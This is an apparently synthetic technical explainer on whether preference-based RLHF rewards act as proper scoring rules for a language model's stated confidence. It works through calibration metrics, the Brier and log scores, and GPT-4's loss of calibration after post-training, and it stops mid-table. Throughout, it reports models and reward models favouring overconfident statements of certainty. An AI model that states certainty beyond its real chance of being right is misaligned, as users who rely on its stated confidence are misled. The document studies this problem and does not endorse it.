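# Can preference-based reward signals function as proper scoring rules for expressed uncertainty?

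## Scoring rules, calibration and preference training

A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring stated probabilities so that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually hold. The first such rule, published in 1950, was for weather forecasts, and economists, psychologists and forecasting tournaments have since adopted the idea. Preference-based rewards instead come from people's choices between answers. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they like better, and train a language model to write the kind of answer people choose.

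Preference training can affect calibration when a model's answers express a degree of certainty, as in "I'm 80% sure" or "I think". Readers rely more on answers that sound more certain. If people also choose answers partly for how sure they sound, training on their choices will change the certainty the model expresses along with the content of its answers. Whether this makes the expressed certainty more accurate depends on the reward each level of confidence receives when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

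### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses about its answer, as a number or in words. It differs from the probability the model computes internally for its next token (a word or piece of a word). Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) note in *CALIBER* that token probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not whether the answer is correct. A model that is partway through a wrong answer can still assign a probability close to 1 to its next word.

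Stated confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the frequency of being right: of the answers that a model gives at 70%, 70% are right. In symbols, Pr(right | stated confidence = q) = q for every q that the model uses. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

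ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Zero is a perfect result. The calculation requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, which is easy for arithmetic and harder for an essay.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If it states 70% confidence every time, all its answers fall into one group whose accuracy matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero, even though the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

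The missing quality is discrimination, which researchers measure with a statistic called AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that always says 70% scores 0.5. If it said 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, its ECE would still be zero, but its AUROC would rise to 0.74. If it then raised those confidences to 100% and 60%, its ECE would rise to 0.10 but its AUROC would stay at 0.74. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the reason, which is that AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidences.

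In practice, too, one method can do better than another on ECE but worse on AUROC. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared ways of attaching a confidence to the answers of a model that got 63% of its questions right on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state had a fairly low ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The average probability of the tokens in the answer had a better AUROC, 0.72, but a worse ECE, 0.36.

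Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, saw a similar split develop as they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that includes a scoring rule. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model's stated confidence still took only a few high values. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

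### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what turned out to be true. For a single answer there are two possible outcomes, right and wrong, so two functions describe the whole rule: f(q), the payment for stating confidence q when the answer is right, and g(q), the payment when it is wrong. A forecaster who thinks the answer has a chance p of being right expects to receive

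p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q).

The rule is proper if no q yields a higher expected payment than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q yields less. This is the two-outcome case of the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). They treat scores as rewards to maximise. Much of the later literature treats them as losses to minimise, which only reverses the signs.

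The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper, and the linear rule is not proper at all.

| Rule | Payment if right, f(q) | Payment if wrong, g(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −(1 − q)² | −q² |
| Log score | ln q | ln(1 − q) |
| Linear rule | −(1 − q) | −q |

The Brier score deducts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The linear rule deducts the gap without squaring it.

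A forecaster who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right could say 50%, 70% or 100%. Under the Brier score, saying 70% gives −0.09 if the answer is right (probability 0.7) and −0.49 if it is wrong (probability 0.3), for an average of −0.21. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Expected score at a belief of 70% | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | **−0.21** | −0.30 |
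| Log score | −0.69 | **−0.61** | −∞ |
| Linear rule | −0.50 | −0.42 | **−0.30** |

The linear rule is the only one under which the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Each extra percentage point of stated confidence gains 0.01 if the answer is right and loses 0.01 if it is wrong. A forecaster who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong therefore raises their expected score with every extra point, up to 100%. One whose belief is below 50% does best by reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery remark that the linear score fails to be proper "despite its intuitive appeal", and similar rewards still appear. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention a recent one in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It deducts the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and they class it as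 not proper. The smoothing probably weakens the incentive to report extreme confidence, because an absolute difference is smallest, on average, at the median of the target, and the median of a smoothed accuracy need not be 0 or 1.

The expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster believes and q is the probability they state. The first term reflects how uncertain the question is, and the forecaster can't change it by stating a different probability. The second term is the penalty for misstating the belief, which in the example is 0.04 for saying 50% and 0.09 for saying 100%. Under the log score, this penalty has no upper limit, and a single wrong answer stated at 100% incurs an infinite penalty.

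A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, is proper but not strictly proper. Stating p earns the same reward as stating any other confidence, so the model has no incentive to state p. Much of the training of models on mathematics and programming uses a reward like this.

A strictly proper rule also rewards discrimination. In the example of the 100 questions, the average Brier deduction is 0.21 for the model that always says 70% and 0.17 for the one that says 90% and 50%. The overconfident version, which says 100% and 60%, still does better than the constant one, with a deduction of 0.18. The classifier on HotpotQA did slightly worse than a constant would have, with a Brier deduction of 0.24 compared with about 0.23 for stating 63% on every question.

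The first published rule already had this property. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the U.S. Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected. In his example of ten daily forecasts, it rained on three days. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished some days from others, scored 0.19 (lower is better). His figures are double what the formula above would give because he adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain. He also warned forecasters against "putting down only zeros and unities" when their skill did not justify it.

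### The condition for two outcomes

It is possible to tell whether a rule is proper without trying out beliefs one by one. Consider a forecaster who states q and thinks of going slightly higher. If the answer is right, the payment rises at the rate f′(q). If it is wrong, the payment falls at the rate −g′(q). For someone whose belief really is q, the two effects must cancel on average, or a small exaggeration or understatement would pay. So q·f′(q) must equal (1 − q)·(−g′(q)), which means

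f′(q) : −g′(q) = (1 − q) : q.

At each confidence q, the marginal gain when right and the marginal loss when wrong are in the ratio 1 − q to q. At 50% they are equal. At 90%, a small increase in confidence can gain only a ninth as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong.

The condition is equivalent to f′(q) = (1 − q)·w(q) and g′(q) = −q·w(q) for some weight w that is never negative. The slope of the expected payment is then (p − q)·w(q). If w is positive everywhere, the expected payment rises until q reaches p and falls after that, so its only peak is at p. The Brier score has w = 2 everywhere. The log score has w = 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The linear rule sets the gain, f′(q), equal to the loss, −g′(q), at every level of confidence, which satisfies the condition only at 50%.

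Several people reached this result by different routes. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, who state it for losses, credit the version with derivatives to Shuford and his co-workers, who published in 1966. Leonard Savage's version of 1971 starts from G(q), the payment that an honest forecaster with belief q expects. A rule is proper when G is convex (it curves upwards) and

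f(q) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q), g(q) = G(q) − q·G′(q).

When expected payment is plotted against the true chance, always stating q gives a straight line that touches the curve G at q and otherwise lies on or below it. An honest forecaster's expected payment is on the curve, so misstating the chance can lower it but never raise it. Differentiating the two formulas gives the ratio condition again, with w equal to the second derivative of G.

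Mark Schervish gave the weight w a practical meaning in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Someone who acts on an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold of 95% loses more by acting on a wrong answer than by ignoring a right one. The weight at each threshold is how much the rule counts the mistakes of people who use that threshold. The philosopher Levinstein states the theorem in reverse, saying that averaging the losses from the decisions a credence might lead to produces a proper scoring rule. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives the most weight to extreme ones. A perfect forecaster's best report is the same under every strictly proper rule, but rules with different weights can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*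 (2025).

Gneiting and Raftery brought this work together and extended it from yes-or-no events to forecasts of almost any kind. Work on language models mostly cites the 2007 journal version of their paper. Tan and colleagues have since restated the ratio condition for rewards that depend on a model's stated confidence.

### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people, or sometimes other models, choosing the better of two answers to a prompt. Some interfaces also have them rate how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that nearly everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. He says data is collected in this form because judging an answer is much easier than writing one, and because many requests, such as one for a short poem,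 have no correct answer to check against.

The next step turns the choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, such that

Pr(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The log-odds of choosing A thus equal the difference between the two scores. With equal scores the choice is a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, to predict the recorded choices. For each pair the training loss is

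−ln Pr(chosen answer wins over rejected answer),

averaged over all the pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every answer's score changes nothing.

This loss is the negative of the log score, so it is strictly proper for the probability that a rater will choose an answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising it recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can represent them. If none can, for example because people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result is the closest fit the model allows.

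The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process could carry the policy far from the text it originally learned to write, into odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

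average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's. The number β sets how strict the penalty is.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A small difference in reward can therefore greatly change how often the policy expresses high confidence. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in that one says 90% and the other 60%, and the reward model scores the first 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of the confident version over the cautious one grow by a factor of e², or about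 7.4. If the starting model wrote the cautious version four times as often, the ideal policy would write the confident one nearly twice as often. A stricter penalty would shrink the change, but the confident version would still get the higher reward. With the penalty in place, even a strictly proper reward would not by itself bring a policy all the way to honest figures if the starting model seldom wrote them.

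Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It uses the same solution in reverse to calculate an answer's reward from how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting model was. Developers can put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

### The test for a reward

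The scoring-rule formula applies to any reward, even one not designed with probabilities in mind. Suppose the answer is fixed and only the stated confidence q varies. The average reward is f(q) when the answer is right and g(q) when it is wrong, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). The reward acts as a strictly proper scoring rule for stated confidence if, for every p, q = p is the only value that maximizes this expected reward.

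The chance p depends on the information the model has. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance of solving a problem, judged before any reasoning, from the chance that a given finished answer is right, and the two can differ widely for the same question. A model that expresses certainty in words has only a few levels to choose from, so it cannot match p exactly. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a suitable strictly proper reward makes one of the two levels nearest to p the best choice.

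A reward passes the test if the stated confidence that earns the most equals the chance of being right, but training on such a reward may still not find that confidence. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the reward added a Brier score to a point for correctness, so honest figures earned the most. Before training, however, fewer than 5% of the model's answers stated a confidence below 50%. Training can reinforce only what the model produces, so it had few low figures to reinforce. A reward that fails the test has a more basic fault, because better training would move the model's stated confidence further from its chance of being right.

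## GPT-4's lost calibration and the conditions a preference reward must meet

### The GPT-4 plot

Much of the debate about preference training and calibration goes back to a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, A, B, C and D. It grouped these probabilities by size and checked how often the answers in each group were correct. Before post-training, when GPT-4 had only learned to predict text, the probabilities matched the frequencies closely, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE on the same questions was 0.074.

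Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's poorer calibration, because the versions from before and after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. They differed in how they spread probability over the options.

An ECE of 0.074 may be worse than it sounds, because the graphs count all four letters of each question. Suppose a model put all its probability on one letter and was right 86% of the time, which is GPT-4's score on the full benchmark. Its probability would be 14 points too high for the chosen letter and about 5 points too low for each of the other three, since between them they are correct 14% of the time. Averaged over the four letters, these errors give an ECE of about 0.07. If OpenAI averaged its figure this way, 0.074 could come from a model that put nearly all its probability on a single letter.

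Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had found the same thing a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before any RLHF. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But good calibration required showing the model the lettered options before it chose, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

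The team then tested a version that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. Temperature divides the log-odds between any two options by a fixed number, so at 2.5, odds of 32 to 1 shrink to 4 to 1. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no change of temperature could undo.

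*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares training methods more directly by following Mistral-7B through three stages: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that then went through DPO. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so two wordings of the same answer count together. The base model and the fine-tuned version were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this difference to the training losses, which were proper for the first two versions but not for the last. More precisely, DPO's loss is a log score for which answer a rater chose, whereas ordinary text prediction uses a log score for which token came next.

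The damage is not always permanent. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, and trains copies of it further on the same seven tasks by three methods. Fine-tuning on example answers, including correct solutions the model itself had written, gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

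Rewards may not be the only cause of the lost calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes part of the loss to the conversational format, since chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

Many people read the GPT-4 graphs as a sign that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence to users. Laird, who writes about forecasting, at first thought they showed that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He credits comments by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, with clearing up the confusion.

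The graphs concern token probabilities. Laird's example is a chatbot asked how likely it is that a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Its top reply might be "90%", and it might assign that reply a probability of 80%. The user sees the 90%, but OpenAI measured probabilities like the 80%.

A sensible reward should make a model's token probabilities less calibrated. Suppose answer A has an 80% chance of being right, answer B has a 20% chance, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.8. A model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The better policy is to answer A every time, so the token probability for A is close to 100% even though A is right in only 80% of such cases. In the online discussion of the graphs in March 2023, one commenter argued that users usually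 want this, though "probably A" would be better still.

The same result follows from the theory of scoring rules. When a model samples its answers, its average reward on a question equals the probability it gave to the right answer, which is the linear rule up to a constant. Pre-training uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Moving from pre-training to a reward for right answers therefore replaces a strictly proper rule for token probabilities with an improper one.

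The KL penalty stops the probabilities from going all the way to 0 and 100%. This may be why a change of temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. Take questions with two possible answers, a starting model with perfectly calibrated probabilities, and a penalty strength β of one third, chosen to suit the example. The formula for the ideal policy then gives these results:

| Probability of the likelier answer | | | |
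|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (calibrated) | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| After training | 73% | 96% | 99.6% |
| After training, at temperature 2.5 | 60% | 78% | 91% |

Training exaggerates the probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so they still indicate which answers are doubtful, and rescaling them with a single temperature recovers most of that information. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4's calibration after post-training was much better for probabilities between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%, which this simple argument doesn't explain.

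### Asking the model how sure it is

Users mostly see what a model writes, not its token probabilities. In 2023 tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF, the confidence the models stated when asked was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities. On questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, the stated confidence often had an ECE about half as large.

That result is weaker evidence for RLHF than it may seem, because it compares written confidence with token probabilities that RLHF had already distorted. Written confidence could be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. The result also doesn't show whether RLHF made the models' written confidence better or worse. A commenter in the 2023 discussion had guessed that the models would do about equally well before and after RLHF when asked, with a modest improvement if the developers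 were careful about the feedback.

Correcting a model's token probabilities doesn't fix how it expresses uncertainty in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a test of Anthropic's remedy, which is to raise the temperature. Even at the highest setting, the models produced strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", more often than hedges, such as "I think". Temperature changes how often a model picks each word, but has no particular connection to whether "I'm certain" accompanies correct answers.

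The GPT-4 graphs therefore can't show whether a preference reward is proper for stated confidence. A reward could be strictly proper for the percentage a model writes and still push token probabilities towards 0 and 100%. For example, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the ideal policy under such a reward always writes "80%", which means it gives those tokens a probability of 100%.

### How much better is the better answer?

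The March 2023 discussion also covered stated confidence. One commenter found it curious that RLHF didn't seem to reduce to a proper loss on factual questions, and thought it would probably be better if it did. A respondent agreed that RLHF probably doesn't amount to a proper scoring rule, even when users ask the model to put a number on its uncertainty, and attributed this to the learned reward making poor quantitative trade-offs. The respondent considered the graphs a separate matter, because even under a good reward, a model that has to say yes or no should give the likelier answer.

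The trade-off is between the extra reward for confidence when an answer is right and the extra penalty for confidence when it is wrong. A reward model can get the direction of both effects right but their relative size wrong.

In a talk on truthfulness covered by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed reducing made-up answers in two steps. Developers would first fine-tune the model on examples that teach it how to express uncertainty or admit a mistake, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. But he said OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better without effectively signaling how much better or more correct it was. Annotators also often lacked the information to check a claim, so their approval depended on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

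The scoring rules support his point about rankings. An annotator who knows the truth and always prefers the statement that gave it more probability would rank 90% above 60% if the answer is right, and 60% above 90% if it is wrong. The log score, the Brier score and the linear rule all rise with the probability given to the actual outcome, so they rank any two statements in the same order as this annotator. No number of perfectly consistent rankings could therefore distinguish the log and Brier scores, which are strictly proper, from the linear rule, which isn't.

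Preference data can still contain information about the size of the difference between two answers, because annotators are not perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons with another has a larger lead in reward than one that wins 60%. The lead measures how reliably people choose the answer, which need not match how much more accurate it is. If everyone notices and prefers a trivial improvement, the lead is large. Whether the reward works as a proper scoring rule for stated confidence depends on how these choice rates vary with the two stated confidences and with the truth.

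### Conditions on the annotators' choices

The conditions below follow from the standard definitions of the Bradley–Terry model and a proper scoring rule. They assume the most favourable case, an annotator who knows whether the answer is right. The annotator sees the same answer twice with different stated confidences and picks one version. Real annotators often don't know whether the answer is right, which adds another source of error.

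With f and g again standing for the rewards when the answer is right and when it is wrong, the log-odds of choosing confidence a over confidence b under the Bradley–Terry model are

f(a) − f(b) if the answer is right, and g(a) − g(b) if it is wrong.

With p as the chance of being right, the reward is strictly proper if

p × (log-odds of choosing q over p when right) + (1 − p) × (log-odds of choosing q over p when wrong) < 0

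for every p and every q other than p. The condition concerns averages of log-odds. A majority of annotators preferring the honest figure is not enough, because choice rates and log-odds don't average in the same way.

For small changes in confidence, this becomes the ratio condition from the first section. At a stated confidence of 90%, the log-odds that annotators prefer a slightly higher number when the answer is right must be one ninth of the log-odds that they prefer the lower number when the answer is wrong. At 99%, they must be one ninety-ninth. Annotators would have to object to overconfidence far more strongly than they reward well-founded confidence, and the ratio between the two would have to grow as p/(1 − p) as the stated confidence p rises.

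The condition is looser when the two confidences are further apart, such as 90% and 60%. A proper reward must favour the 90% version when the chance of being right is 90%, and the 60% version when the chance is 60%, so the two versions must earn the same expected reward at some chance between 60% and 90%. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring the 90% version when the answer is right must be between one ninth and two thirds of the log-odds of preferring the 60% version when the answer is wrong.

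This gives a test that a developer could run on real annotators. If they choose the 90% version of right answers 75% of the time, they must choose the 60% version of wrong answers at least 84% of the time. Otherwise the reward will favour saying 90% for some answers that are less than 60% likely to be right. A reward that fails this test is not proper, though one that passes could still fail for another pair of confidences.

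Here is how the main rules look as patterns of choice between the two versions:

| Reward | Picks 90% when right | Picks 90% when wrong | 90% earns more if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 60% | 20% | above 77% |
| Brier score | 54% | 39% | above 75% |
| Brier score × 10 | 82% | 1% | above 75% |
| Linear rule | 57% | 43% | above 50% |
| Same preference for 90% whatever the truth | 75% | 75% | anything |

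Preferences yield the log score if annotators choose each version of an answer in proportion to the probability it gave to the truth. Suppose one version states 90% confidence and the other 60%. When the answer is right, the versions gave the truth 0.9 and 0.6, so annotators pick the 90% version in 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of cases. When it is wrong, the versions gave the truth 0.1 and 0.4, so annotators pick the 90% version in 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of cases. In general, the log-odds of choosing confidence a over confidence b are ln a − ln b when the answer is right and ln(1 − a) − ln(1 − b) when it is wrong. These are differences of log scores, so a reward model that fits the choices perfectly gives the log score plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones. The constants don't affect which confidence earns the most for a given answer.

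People probably don't choose like this without special instructions. An annotator who knows that an answer is right has little reason to pick the less confident version 40% of the time. More decisive choices could also produce a proper reward, as the Brier score multiplied by ten shows, but the imbalance would have to remain. If annotators pick the confident version of right answers 82% of the time, they must pick it for at most about 10% of wrong answers.

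If annotators treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, the reward is the linear rule or has the same fault. Suppose they pick the 90% version of right answers 75% of the time and the 60% version of wrong answers 75% of the time. Although they spot deserved and undeserved confidence equally well, the average log-odds for an answer with a 60% chance of being right are 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.22 in favour of saying 90%. If the log-odds are equal and opposite for every pair of confidences, extreme reports earn the most, as they do under the linear rule. The reward is exactly linear if each extra point of confidence also changes the log-odds by the same amount at every level.

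If annotators prefer the more confident version of an answer whether or not it is right, reporting 100% confidence always earns the most reward, even when the answer is almost certainly wrong. Annotators might have this preference because they like a firm tone or don't check the facts. Researchers have measured a preference for high stated confidence in some reward models.

If annotators always make the same choice, no finite rewards can fit their choices exactly. The training loss keeps falling as the gap in reward grows, so the size of the gap depends on details such as when training stops. This also applies to ideal annotators who always choose the higher confidence when the answer is right and the lower one when it is wrong. Their choices don't imply that the penalty at 90% should be nine times the gain, so any such imbalance in the learned reward would have to come from somewhere else.

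### A proper loss for the wrong target

A reward model trained with a strictly proper loss can still produce an improper reward for expressed uncertainty, because the loss is proper only for predicting the annotators' choices. If annotators treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, the most accurate reward model reproduces that symmetry and the incentive to report extreme confidence that comes with it. More data from the same annotators, or a larger reward model, would only reproduce the pattern more accurately.

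The same kind of loss does produce calibrated confidence when its target is whether answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. They then added an extra output and trained the model to predict how likely it was to answer a given question correctly. The loss was again a log score, but it compared the prediction with whether the model's answers were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated.

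Those predictions transferred less well to other tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the average Brier deduction was 0.43, whereas a constant prediction of 50% would have lost only 0.25. The model was predicting low chances of success for nearly everything. After training also included LAMBADA and two other tasks, the deduction fell to 0.11. A strictly proper loss and the right target were enough for familiar questions, but the model also needed suitable training data to handle unfamiliar ones.

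Preference data has a similar coverage problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true choice probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data. If annotators rarely compare two versions of an answer that differ only in confidence, the reward model has to infer the rewards for different confidence levels from comparisons between answers that also differ in content, length and style.

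Pukdee and colleagues also show that the amount of data needed depends on how decisive the choices are and on how well the comparisons link the answers together. This is a serious obstacle for confidence, because choices between neighbouring levels are nearly even. Annotators who follow the log score would pick 91% over 90% for a right answer in 50.3% of cases, and it would take about 130,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from an even split by two standard errors. They would pick 90% over 60% in 60% of cases, which would take about 100 comparisons to distinguish. A developer would do better to compare widely spaced levels and let the reward model interpolate between them, but the ratio condition would then depend on how it interpolates.

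Another result in their paper suggests a quick check on a dataset. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are statistically independent, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. For the reward to match the log score, this ratio must be 1.5 times as high for right answers stated at 90% confidence as for those stated at 60%. For wrong answers, the ratio at 90% must be a quarter of the ratio at 60%.

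### What the KL penalty does to an honest report

The KL penalty keeps a policy from stating p every time even when the reward is exactly the log score, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose the starting model states every confidence between 0 and 100% equally often, and the answer has a chance p of being right. The ideal policy then states confidence q with a density proportional to

e^((p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q))/β) = q^(p/β) × (1 − q)^((1 − p)/β).

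This is a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its peak is at q = p, so the honest figure is still the most frequent one. Its average is

(p + β) / (1 + 2β).

With p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average report is 1.0 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, and a typical report differs from that average by about 10 percentage points. The penalty pulls the average towards 50% because that is the starting model's average report. For answers with a 10% chance of being right, the average report would be 17%. If the starting model mostly stated high confidence, the penalty would pull reports upwards instead.

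The linear rule's expected reward is (2p − 1)·q plus a constant. Under the same penalty, this leads to the more surprising average reports in the lower half of this table.

| Chance of being right | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, β = 0.1 | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| Log score, β = 0.01 | 60% | 70% | 89% |
| Linear rule, β = 0.1 | 66% | 77% | 88% |
| Linear rule, β = 0.01 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

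At β = 0.1, the linear rule's average stated confidence for answers with a 90% chance of being right is closer to the truth than the log score's, because the penalty and the incentive to exaggerate happen to offset each other. When β falls to 0.01, the log score's averages approach the true chances, while the linear rule's approach 100%. Good average calibration after a single training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward is proper. A better check is to weaken the penalty, or train for longer, and see whether stated confidence settles at the actual accuracy or keeps moving past it.

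### How well hedging marks errors in current models

People seldom ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so much of the confidence they see is in its ordinary wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that wording separates right answers from wrong ones in five open-weight models, among them Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompts didn't ask the models to say how confident they were.

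Two raters graded the answers and coded their wording. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Emphatic wording such as "definitely" appeared in only 2.1% of wrong answers, so most errors were plain statements. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

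Missing information made little difference to how often the models hedged their wrong answers. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of them wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

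The study's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedges. Coding the wording also took some judgement, and the raters agreed only moderately at first, reaching full agreement after they reread the definitions and rescored it. Sadi and colleagues limit their claims to the models' behaviour, so the results don't show how much of that behaviour comes from preference training.

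These hedges could lower a reader's average Brier deduction only slightly. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones about 60%. A reader who used those rates as probabilities would have an average deduction of about 0.239, compared with 0.247 for a reader who ignored the wording and gave every answer a probability of 56%, the overall accuracy.

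## Do people choose the confident answer? Evidence from preference data

A preference reward is a proper scoring rule for stated confidence only if raters object to confident errors much more strongly than they like confident right answers. Research on how people respond to confident and hedged answers covers several habits that are easy to confuse. People may prefer a confident tone when comparing two answers, rely more on an answer that sounds sure, and trust a source less once they learn that it was confidently wrong.

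### Hedges and strengtheners in four datasets

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang, Xiang Ren and Maarten Sap investigated where models' overconfident wording comes from. To recognise such wording, they had nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families answer MMLU questions, usually asking them to express certainty or explain their reasoning. They read the replies and wrote search patterns for the phrases they found, repeating this six times until hand checks showed over 90% accuracy. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

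The team then measured how often such phrases occur in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. The datasets contain answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, summaries, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dialogues, and synthetic instructions whose labels may not come from people. The team also used the reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, and asked people whether they would rely on similar replies.

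| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Average reward-model score | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89% |
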